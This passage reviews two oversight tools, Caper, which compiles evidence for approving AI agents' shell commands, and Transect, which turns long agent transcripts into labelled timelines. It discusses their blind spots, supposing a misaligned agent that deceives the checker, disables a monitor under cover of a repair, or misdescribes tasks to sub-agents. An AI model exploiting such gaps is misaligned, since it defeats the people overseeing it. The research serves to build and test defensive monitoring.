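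Caper runs commands for real, so it cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated environment. The team therefore switched off the network, which many ordinary tasks need. Caper also covers only shell commands, and each report describes a single run, although a program may behave differently the next time. Wu and colleagues designed it for agents that make mistakes, overstep a request or follow planted instructions. They did not test Caper against an adversary that adapts to it, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against a misaligned model that knows the system is there and tries to deceive it.

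Caper uses ordinary software, not a model, to compile evidence from recorded events. A model then decides, and the user does not have to see the evidence. A person could still read it, because half of the reports were smaller than a kilobyte, about a long paragraph. The raw recordings were typically 62.5 kilobytes. Wu and colleagues did not test the reports on people, but they recommend adding human review for high-stakes actions.

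### Reading long transcripts

Approval tools deal with one action at a time, but a reviewer who investigates afterwards may face hundreds of pages of transcript. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs for investigating such transcripts. The software puts an agent's whole run on one timeline and links each label or event to the transcript turns it came from.

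Transect fills the timeline using two kinds of programs. Structural scanners copy facts the transcript already records, such as when a person sent a message or how many tokens the agent used. Judged scanners use an AI model to classify what the agent was doing. Reviewers choose the categories in advance and can reuse them for similar runs. Docent, another tool for exploring transcripts with an AI assistant, relies more on interactive search.

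The demonstration used a run of almost 13 million tokens in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The main agent handed work to sub-agents 79 times, and the sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens. A person who read only the main agent's messages would have missed most of the work.

The timeline showed a long period of technical setup, then cycles of building and testing, and finally a lot of writing and self-review. The model that labelled the transcript classed only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Each output could have only one main label, so Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the agent didn't do that activity. The same caution applies when searching for misbehaviour, because if an agent disabled a monitor while repairing a program, the step's label might mention only the repair.

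An automated reader can make mistakes, and text in the transcript can mislead it. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify every output five times to measure how stable the labels were, and all five answers agreed for 81.7% of outputs. A model can repeat the same error, so agreement does not show that a label is correct. The agent whose run it judged was also based on Opus 4.7, so the two might share blind spots. The researchers say that testing accuracy would require labels from independent human experts, which they did not collect. They also did not measure whether reviewers found more problems with Transect than without it.

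Transect's overview is partly a model's summary, but it links to the source turns. These links are the main safeguard, since a reviewer who doubts a label can read the text behind it. They help only with labels the reviewer decides to check. The reviewer also reads the source text through a viewer, which may not show hidden characters, so warnings about those characters are still useful.

Some labels depend on the agent's own account. Transect classifies sub-agents by the instructions the main agent gave them, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that a sub-agent may have done something else. If a misaligned agent described a task misleadingly in those instructions, the label could repeat the false description. For the demonstration, the researchers added a program that traced which agents wrote and read shared files. It found 922 cases in which one agent opened a file another had written, but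 the purpose of 558 remained unclear.

They also searched three public databases for the 46 references in the agent's finished paper and could not confirm 18 of them, compared with four of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. A reference missing from the databases may still be real, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agent invented any. But it gives a reviewer 18 specific references to check, without relying on the agent's account or a model's opinion of the transcript.
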